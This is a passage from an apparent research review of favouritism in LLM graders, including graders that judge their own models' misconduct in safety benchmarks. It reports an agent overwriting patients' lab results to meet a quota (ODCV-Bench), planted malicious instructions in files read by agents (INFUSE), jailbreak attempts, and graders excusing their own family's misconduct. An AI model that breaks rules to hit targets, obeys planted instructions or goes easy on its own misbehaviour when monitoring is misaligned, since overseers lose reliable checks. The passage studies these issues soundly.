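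**Task and subjectivity.** The label may affect subjective judgments, such as whether a set of story elements is original, more than questions with a correct answer, such as whether a patch contains a security flaw. The results for research proposals fit this explanation fairly well, since the label changed ratings of novelty and excitement but not of expected effectiveness.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then let it reconsider. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the conversation showed its earlier choice and in 32.5% when "xx" replaced the choice. Seeing the choice also made the model more confident in it. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another language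 model, so the source of an answer can matter even when the question has a right answer.

Uncertainty may explain these results better than subjectivity does. Kumaran and colleagues made their questions hard enough that the model got only about three quarters right, whereas the patch graders could separate working from failing code almost perfectly in the baseline. An unsure grader has more reason to rely on who gave the answer. In the latitude experiment, however, the model saw its choice in its own earlier turn and also read a sentence calling it "your original answer", so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the statement.

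Chae and colleagues' full label described the set as the grader's own selection, "made earlier as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". This implied that the grader had already judged these elements to be the best available, so a low score would contradict that judgement. "You wrote this" does not imply such an endorsement, since a model can write a patch without thinking it is good.

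Chae and colleagues used sets with no stated author as the baseline for both labels. Khullar and colleagues tried several baseline wordings, including "another model wrote this", and found only minor differences between them. If their graders penalised other models as Chae and colleagues' did, that wording would have made the effect of layout look slightly larger than it was. The choice of baseline cannot explain why the statements had so little effect, because Khullar and colleagues also compared them with a prompt that named no author.

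The two studies also shared no graders, and Chae and colleagues' graders were mostly newer. Newer models might respond more to a statement about authorship, or the difference might come entirely from the tasks. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same models rate both patches and story elements, with each kind of attribution.

### Whether models notice that a text is not theirs

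Researchers often write text into a model's turn and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. If the model can tell that it did not write the text, it may not treat the text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted a passage arguing for the opposite choice into the model's turn, and later asked the model whether anyone had inserted text there.

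Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the inserted passages, depending on where they appeared, and had no false positives. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong. A writing style unlike the model's own mainly affected whether it flagged the passage, while an uncharacteristic opinion mainly affected whether it returned to its usual preference.

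Models rarely mention that a message has been replaced unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant messages in existing conversations and tested 14 models. When asked, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished original from replaced messages with an AUROC of 0.80. When told only to continue, the models almost never objected, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

Some apparent self-recognition comes from other clues. In records of coding work, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim authorship when the attempt had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags, which the testing software had added by accident, as a sign that it had not written a message. A grader might likewise deny writing a patch because it failed, which would counteract the leniency towards failing patches that Khullar and colleagues found.

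With no such clues, some models judge authorship by the layout. Li and colleagues used short, neutral descriptions that none of their 25 models had written. Seven models were still clearly more likely to say they had written a description when it appeared in an assistant message. In six of the seven, Li and colleagues located the internal signal that marks a message as the model's own. When they replaced it with the signal for a user's message, the models stopped claiming the text. Even removing an empty reasoning block from the assistant message lowered the probability that Qwen3.8-27B would claim the description from 0.79 to 0.10. An experimenter could easily overlook such a detail and conclude that the layout has no effect on a grader.

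A model may also react to its own writing without being able to say that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same questions. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model they studied most closely, the difference was largest when the answer appeared in an assistant message. Khullar and colleagues' ratings were also most biased when a model's own text appeared in an assistant message, but nobody has shown a causal link between certainty about the next word and approval of a patch.

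When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone had prefilled its answer, it could often tell, but it used a different internal process that started only when they asked. Asking a grader whether it wrote a text is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will grade that text leniently. A more reliable check is to have the grader rate its own fresh output in both the original conversation and a new one, and compare the scores.

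## Studies of favouritism when no author is named

Two of Popov's three graders favoured texts from their own model family even without a byline. Many other studies have measured this kind of favouritism. It is hard to measure because a grader's own text may actually be better.

### Recognition and familiarity

An early explanation was that graders favour their own texts because they recognise them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. The models tended to prefer their own. When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to reach over 90% accuracy. The better a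 model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could still show that something other than quality affected the models' preferences. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to those of GPT-3.5 in 70% of comparisons, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60%. If both models judged by the same standard of quality, the two figures would add up to 100%, because a win for one is a loss for the other. In the experiment, such pairs added up to more than 100%.

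A rival explanation, first published later in 2024, is that graders favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Then

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

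*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight models' judgements with human votes in conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people had preferred it. Where people had preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed with them only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

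Most of the six open-weight models favoured answers with low perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. Whether the answer was their own made little difference to most of the models. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they did not test whether perplexity explains the bias in the model where it was largest.

GPT-4's 52-point gap may also exaggerate its bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs counted (88%), and some of the 278 votes against it were probably careless or nearly arbitrary. A grader that correctly preferred GPT-4's answer in those cases would still look biased.

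### When a grader is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model writes better answers than a weak one, so it should prefer its own answers more often. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved preference from bias by using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. The models that solved more of the tasks were also better at grading them.

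The most informative pairs are those with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in such a pair of maths solutions, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. For example, if its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in 92 of the 96 and in three of the other four, then it is right in 92 of the 95 pairs where it chooses its own answer, but fails to recognise three of its four mistakes.

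Those missed mistakes may still not be favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong probably doesn't understand it well, so it would struggle to grade anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = support for the grader's own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

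The control compares the probability that a grader votes for its own wrong answer with the probability that it votes for another model's wrong answer, when each is paired with the same correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B graded maths answers, the probability was 54.1% for its own wrong answers and 34.1% for other models' wrong answers, so only 20 of the 54 percentage points were self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

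When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with their control, the result turned negative, with GPT-4 giving its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 had judged which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 tends to prefer the same summaries as GPT-4, the GPT-4 summaries it judged inferior may have been unusually poor. GPT-4 could then have rejected those summaries while still favouring its own in general.

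The 89.6% average also obscures large effects in some of the stronger models. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B still had a self-preference of 19 points and Llama 3.3 70B had one of 23, though each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. The control could also understate same-family preference. If some of the substitute answers come from models in the grader's family, subtracting the grader's support for those answers removes part of any preference for that family.

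**Tasks without a correct answer.** Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, people rated the 5,364 answers for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models graded them. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in outline is

grader's score = strictness + slope × human score + bonus for own text + bonus for family's text

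The slope allows for graders that spread their scores more or less widely than people do. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and the GPT and Claude graders also gave one to other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral graders showed no family bonus, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their human ratings warranted. The bonuses were small, but because nearly all average scores fell between 0.9 and 1, a bonus of about 0.02 was enough to affect the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

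If the human raters miss a real difference in quality, this method can wrongly count it as favouritism. That is a serious concern because the raters' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from graders in another model family, so errors by the human raters probably don't explain the whole effect.

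### Comparing graders instead of candidates

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured same-family preference without needing a correct score for every text. They used four open-weight model families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a grader from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model graded its own text, so any favouritism was towards other models in the same family.

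A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the researchers averaged the two orders. Let P(j, c) be the average support that grader j gave to candidate family c. Each comparison shares out exactly one point, so every grader's average over the four candidates is 0.5. With no differences in strictness left, the statistical model by Dubois and colleagues reduces to

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

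Here b(c), the author term, is the general strength of family c's texts, and g(j, c), the interaction term, is the extra support those texts get from grader j. The four values of b add up to zero, as do the values of g for each grader and for each candidate.

An obvious way to look for favouritism by family f is to ask whether its grader supports f's texts more than it supports the others. In a table with a row for each grader and a column for each candidate, this comparison stays within one row. Because the values add up to zero, the other three candidates average −b(f)/3 and −g(f, f)/3. So

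row difference = [b(f) + g(f, f)] − [−b(f)/3 − g(f, f)/3] = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

The result still includes b(f), the quality of f's texts, so the better a family's texts are, the more biased its grader will look.

The better comparison stays within one column. It asks whether f's texts get more support from f's grader than from the other three graders. Those graders see texts of the same quality, b(f), and their extra support averages −g(f, f)/3. So

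column difference = [b(f) + g(f, f)] − [b(f) − g(f, f)/3] = 4/3 × g(f, f)

The quality term cancels, leaving only the extra support from the family's own grader. The table gives both results. The row differences for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published averages.

| Family | Support from its own grader | That grader's support for the other families | Row difference | Support from the other graders | Column difference |
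|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The column method shows that Qwen's and Yi's graders favour their own families equally, by 0.076. The row method makes Qwen's grader look strongly biased and Yi's look fair because Qwen wrote the strongest texts, which added 0.084 to its row difference, and Yi wrote the weakest, which subtracted 0.080 from its own. Averaged over the four families, a text got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's grader than from the others.

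The sum used by Panickssery and colleagues makes the same comparison with only two graders. In the invented example, GPT-4's summaries get 70% support from GPT-4 and 40% from GPT-3.5, a difference of 30 points. GPT-3.5 therefore gives its own summaries 60% support, and adding this to GPT-4's 70% for its own gives 130%, which is the same 30 points above 100%.

A column comparison cannot show whether Yi's grader is too generous to Yi's texts or the other graders are too harsh. To check whether real differences in quality contributed to the same-family effect, Awuni and colleagues used pairs on which two human annotators had agreed. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the effect. But the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

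The graders also reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which also removes any family preference from that pair. In the remaining pairs the same-family effect was 21.1 points, though graders that reversed less often, such as Qwen, count for more in that sample. Without Qwen as a grader, the main figure falls from 6.7 to 3.7 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

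**Apparent bias against own answers.** The difference between rows and columns also matters for *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The study had 20 models choose between answers that two referees, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of 10. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured theirs and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers most, choosing them whichever answer came first in only 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Popov later found that Sonnet 5.5 also scored its own family's unlabelled texts lower.

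But this is a row comparison, and its baseline is how often the grader picks a designated answer when both answers come from other models. Either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half of the grader's consistent verdicts, however good the grader's own answers are. If most graders would also have rejected Sonnet's answers in these pairs, Sonnet was not being unusually hard on itself. Only the referees' scores help rule out that possibility, and their correlation with each other was moderate (0.66). Comparing Sonnet's verdicts with other graders' verdicts on the same pairs would give a clearer answer.

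### How much familiarity explains

Awuni and colleagues also used the first 400 characters of each text to measure how predictable it was to each grader. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for texts from the grader's own model family and −1.38 for the rest. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so texts from the grader's own family were much more predictable to it.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate the same-family effect among texts with similar predictability. With controls for quality, length and style, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, which means the odds of support were about 35% higher for a text from the judge's own model family. Adding predictability lowered the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

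This result does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Related models learn from similar data, which could make their texts both more predictable to each other and better by each other's standards. Predictable text may also be clearer. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even when it explains none of the effect they measure. A causal test would vary how predictable texts are to a grader while keeping their quality the same.

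The blind experiment by Chae and colleagues also gives weak support to the familiarity explanation. The models in it wrote no prose of their own and showed no reliable shared self-preference.

### Favouritism under yes-or-no rubrics

In the experiments above, graders mostly chose the better of two texts, whereas graders using a safety rubric usually decide whether one text has a certain trait. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this second format with twelve models from five families. The graders decided whether each text met a single criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. In two of the three sets of tasks, a program could determine the right answer.

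The researchers counted how often a grader passed a text that had failed, and calculated

same-family ratio = rate of wrong passes for relatives ÷ rate of wrong passes for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The grader's own texts are left out, and the table shows the ratios for seven of the twelve graders.

| Grader | Following instructions | Passing software tests | Medical advice |
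|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Most graders were more lenient towards related models on the two checkable tasks, although the margins of error are wide for the instruction-following task. The bias was smaller when graders used yes-or-no rubrics than when they compared two texts directly, so clear criteria evidently reduce favouritism but don't remove it.

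GPT-5's ratio of 11.91 is so large partly because it made few mistakes about unrelated models. It wrongly passed them on 1.9% of the software tests they had failed, which puts the rate for gpt-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, at about 22%. The rate for its own code was 38%. Strong models also make subtler mistakes that any grader would find harder to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5's code and Claude Sonnet 4.5's code had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Sonnet's.

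This could happen even if GPT-5 neither recognises nor likes its own code. To grade the code, it has to work out what the program should do, and a model that misread the problem when writing may misread it the same way when grading. Models with similar training may share such misreadings. The grader would then miss mistakes by models in its own family, even if someone thoroughly disguised the code's style.

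The medical task used human-written criteria, many of them subjective. With no program to check the answers, the researchers used a majority vote of five graders, one from each family. After adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness, they found that it scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100. It scored gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points too low, even though it wrongly credited that model more often than unrelated ones. The ratio counts only errors in the text's favour, so a grader can have a ratio above 1 for a related model and still score that model too low overall.

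Some of the medical criteria describe faults, so a text loses points for meeting them. Self-preference was slightly stronger on these criteria, with odds about 8% higher. A rubric for deception or power-seeking also counts a positive label against the text.

Pombal and colleagues also tested both early explanations, familiarity and recognition, on nine open-weight graders. Familiarity, meaning how predictable a text is to the grader, did not fully explain the favouritism. Even among the most predictable quarter of the programs, graders were 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own programs as to wrongly pass other models' programs. Recognition made a clearer difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for code that a grader identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to identify.

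However, the cause could run the other way, since some models in the study by Wang and colleagues more readily labelled coding attempts as their own when the attempts had succeeded. A grader might label a faulty program as its own because it wrongly judged that the program works, rather than pass the program because it recognised it as its own.

**Thinking before grading.** Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for difficult questions and found no consistent benefit, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5 slightly more accurate on instruction-following but did not reduce its self-preference. Reasoning probably helps a grader solve the problem, and so catch mistakes in any answer, without removing its preference for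 its own answers.

### Machine text against human text

Nearly all of these experiments compare one model's text with another's. If a grader penalised all AI-written text equally, both scores would fall and the comparison would not reveal the bias. Experiments that include human text are better at detecting it.

The best-known study is *AI–AI Bias* (2025), by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked language models to choose between two consumer products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more often than people given the same choices.

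The human choices help test whether the models favoured machine-written descriptions only because they were better. If so, people should have favoured them about as strongly as the models did. But the study included few people, and a description that persuades a person may not be the most informative one. Models may also prefer machine prose because it is familiar, without inferring who wrote it.

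In the older summary experiment, Panickssery and colleagues also found that graders tended to score human summaries below those by models, except for GPT-3.5 on one of the two sets of articles. The graders favoured their own summaries most when the alternative was written by a human. In the health-advice experiment by Sun and colleagues, the models also preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of professionals, although they gave answers lower scores when these were labelled "AI".

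These results are evidence against graders always marking down AI-written text. Current models can often identify such text from a single document, so any penalty they apply for its origin is too small to outweigh their preference for the prose. But these experiments tested which products and prose the models preferred, not how they judged an author's motives.

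## Checks for same-family favouritism in safety evaluations

Safety researchers often use the models they are testing as graders. A few teams have checked whether this biases their results in favour of those models or others from the same family. These checks are more relevant to safety evaluations than experiments with news summaries or product descriptions, because the graders were assessing text for misconduct.

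### Self-judgments in ODCV-Bench

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 tasks that tempt an agent to break a rule to reach a target. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them.

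The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, ran 12 models through two wordings of each task. Four of them, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, also served as graders. They scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as misconduct. The researchers left out each grader's scores for its own runs, then checked what difference this made.

| Grader | Own runs it flagged | Own runs the other three flagged | Difference | Difference on other models' runs |
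|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 | +4.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 | −1.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok were stricter than the other graders on other models' runs but more lenient on their own, so general leniency can't explain how they graded themselves. Gemini was slightly lenient on every model's runs. Claude's result is weak evidence either way, because the other graders found no misconduct in its runs that it could have excused.

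These differences come from very few runs. The published counts imply that GPT-5.5, Grok and Gemini passed a total of ten of their own runs that the other graders flagged, and flagged only one that the others passed. Li, Fung and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

Including the self-judgments would have changed the verdict on 6 of 318 runs, all from misconduct to safe, and left the ranking of the models the same. Li, Fung and colleagues take the shared direction as confirmation of self-preference, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the median rule almost guarantees that direction. When four graders split two against two, the median nearly always falls below 3 and the run counts as safe. Removing a grader who voted "safe" changes the verdict to misconduct, while removing one who voted "misconduct" doesn't change it. Only a few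 combinations of scores would let an added self-judgment change a verdict from safe to misconduct.

In all six cases, one of the three outside graders had also scored the run below 3. Three of the six came from a single task about a purchase order and a budget audit. On that task, GPT-5.5 and Grok were lenient with each other's runs as well as their own, so they may simply have interpreted the task more leniently than Claude and Gemini did.

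The count of six also leaves out Gemini. It passed four of its own runs that the other graders flagged, the most of any grader, but the others' scores were high enough to outweigh Gemini's each time. Counting only changed verdicts can therefore miss a lenient grader when the rest of the panel is strict.

Even a few changed verdicts can affect a particular claim. The benchmark reports that the misconduct rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was on the panel that graded GPT-5.1, but its votes did not count for its own runs. If they had counted, its rate would have been 17.5%, and the rise would have been about 11 points instead of 15.

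The exclusion covered only a grader's own runs. GPT-5.5 still graded two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The comparison in the table's last column mixes models from the grader's own family with unrelated models. ODCV-Bench therefore tests self-preference but not same-family preference.

The researchers also asked every model to grade its own runs. Of the 298 runs that the panel had flagged, the model responsible flagged 247, or 83%. The share ranged from 61% for gpt-oss-20b to 96% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Any self-preference these models have seldom stops them from recognising their own misconduct.

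Li, Fung and colleagues call this gap between judgement and behaviour "deliberative misalignment", meaning that a model acts wrongly although it can tell that the action is wrong. But the grading prompt includes a direct question about unethical behaviour and a rubric, while the agent's prompt is mostly about completing the task, so a model may recognise a problem when grading that it didn't notice when acting. The low scores could mean that gpt-oss-20b is lenient towards itself or that it is a weak grader, and distinguishing the two would require knowing how often it flags other models' misconduct.

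### A small family effect beside a larger error

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured same-family preference more directly in *INFUSE*. Their benchmark plants malicious instructions in files and other material that an agent reads while working, then checks whether the agent obeys them. The main grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the 19 models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 2,996 of the same runs for comparison.

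On runs by GPT models, GPT-4o-mini reported a compromised agent 1.0 percentage points less often than the average of the other two graders, but on runs by other models it did so 1.5 points more often. The difference, 2.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures, measures its leniency towards its own family. GPT-4o-mini's general strictness doesn't affect this figure, though the figure combines its own runs with those of other GPT models. The three graders found compromise in 18% to 20% of runs, so 2.4 points is about an eighth of the typical rate. A difference of that size might change the order of two models with similar scores, but it is small compared with the range across models, from 3% to 42%. Nguyen and colleagues give no margin of error for the 2.4-point figure.

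GPT-4o-mini often failed to notice that an agent had followed a planted instruction, which was a much bigger problem than favouritism. Three people labelled 219 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged that the agent had followed the instruction in 60 of the runs that could be scored, and GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of those (40%). The sample was chosen to include many disputed runs, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

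The benchmark also used programs to look for traces of a successful attack, such as an altered credentials file. The programs found traces in 19.6% of GPT-5.4's runs, while the grader, GPT-4o-mini, reported compromise in only 12.6%. The gap was slightly wider for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different family (11.4% against 3.2%). The gaps are therefore more likely to come from the programs also counting actions the agent would have taken without an attack than from the grader favouring its own family. The researchers found such actions when they read a sample of the disputed runs.

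Small studies can't detect effects of this size. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an attacker model tried to talk Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 into harmful requests, and the same three models graded the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Each model was the target of only five conversations, so changing one verdict would move its rate by 20 points. A bias of 2.4 or even 5 points would be undetectable. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the data cannot show the size or even the direction of any self-judging bias. He had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them.

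The graders agreed unanimously on the four successful attacks. Claude gave the top score of 5 to two harmful answers of its own. The graders disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was a hard 1 or a soft 2, which did not affect the outcome.

### Gemini's generous scores for mental-health advice

A study of psychological safety seems to have found a far larger effect. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 replies to people seeking support, companionship or coaching. The replies came in equal numbers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The graders rated each reply from 0 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and the handling of a crisis, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. Gemini gave the Google models' replies an average of 4.14, and the other two graders gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report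 the gap as a self-preference premium of 0.99.

Much of that 0.99-point gap is general leniency. Over all 3,000 replies, Gemini gave an average score of 4.56, GPT 4.05 and Claude 3.67, which puts Gemini 0.70 above the average of the other two. That difference includes scores for Gemini's own replies. On replies from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, Gemini's scores were about 0.56 points higher than the other graders'. Subtracting this general leniency from the gap leaves 0.43 points, but that result looks different once the same calculation is done for all three graders.

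| Grader | Own family's replies, compared with the other two graders | Other replies, compared with the other two graders (calculated) | Extra for own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

Claude scored its own family's replies slightly lower than the other graders did, but it scored everything else much lower than they did. Relative to its scores for other replies, it therefore favoured its own family more than Gemini did. Keeman and Keeman describe Claude as mildly self-critical because of its slightly lower scores for its own family.

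Even these adjusted figures may not reflect favouritism. All three graders' scores suggest that the Gemini replies were the weakest of the three sets. Gemini gave the other replies an average of about 4.8, so it had little room to score them higher than the other graders did, but plenty of room to do so on weaker replies. Claude marks weak replies down hard, and Gemini's replies had more faults to penalise. Differences in how the two graders spread their scores could therefore produce this table even if authorship had no effect on either.

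Gemini's most alarming verdict was also about another company's model. In the transcript, a user had the means of self-harm in hand, and an Anthropic model answered warmly but did not point to emergency help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the response full marks for empathy and crisis handling, while a psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

### Petri, Bloom and Anthropic's own models

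Anthropic publishes two tools for automated safety testing. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly and gives researchers transcripts of anything worrying. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. In Bloom, a model invents scenarios, plays the user, simulates any tools and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. A lenient grader would lower that share directly, whereas a researcher who reads Petri's transcripts might notice a bad verdict.

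Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did all of these jobs when the researchers tested 16 models from several developers, including Claude models, for traits such as self-preservation. The researchers had compared candidate graders on 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the researchers' own, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers note that they had refined the grading prompts around these models' mistakes, which probably helped the models.

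A high correlation does not rule out favouritism. Suppose human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, half the transcripts come from Claude, and a grader matches the human scores except that it takes two points off Claude's. Its correlation with the human scores would still be about 0.94, but the share of Claude transcripts scoring 7 or more would fall from 40% to 20%. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare the grader's errors on Claude transcripts with its errors on the rest, and 40 transcripts are too few to do that well.

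Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers instructed Claude models to show a quirk, such as flattery, and hid the instruction from the grader. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary Claude models on nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Bloom can evidently detect misbehaviour in Claude. But the test would not reveal whether the grader lowered all Claude models' scores by the same amount, because the difference between the scores would not change.

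The choice of model can also affect Bloom's results in ways other than favouritism. The researchers kept Opus 4.1 as the grader and varied which model ran the conversations. For a quirk in which Claude becomes ever more cheerful, the gap between quirky and ordinary models was about six points with most of the models running the conversations, but about one point with GPT-5. Having another company's model regrade the finished transcripts would not reveal that kind of difference.

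One of Bloom's four benchmarks, "self-preferential bias", tests whether the model being evaluated favours its own work, not whether the grader is biased. The model reads that one of several options, for example research abstracts of similar quality, is its own work, and then chooses the best. A separate grader scores whether the model favoured itself.

Bloom's test follows one in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, the card reports how much more often a model picks an option once it is tied to the model's name, while Bloom reports only how often the model favours itself. The card's measure is closer to a label swap because it accounts for how often the model would have picked that option anyway. Both tests ranked four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Claude Sonnet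 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

This disclosure helps predict how Claude would treat work that carries its name, but it does not cover a Claude grader reading an unlabelled transcript from another Claude model, as is usual in a safety evaluation. In Popov's experiments, the names mattered much less than something in the writing itself, so a model could do well on the system card's test and still favour its family. In Bloom's version, Opus 4.1 was both the grader and one of the four models ranked.

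### How far graders disagree about deception

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano to decide whether answers were deceptive, given the question, a reference answer, and the answering model's reasoning and final answer. For 600 of these answers, half of them flagged as deceptive, the researchers gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

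| Pair of graders | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.8% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-Nano and Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.2% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.7% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.2% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 0.39 |

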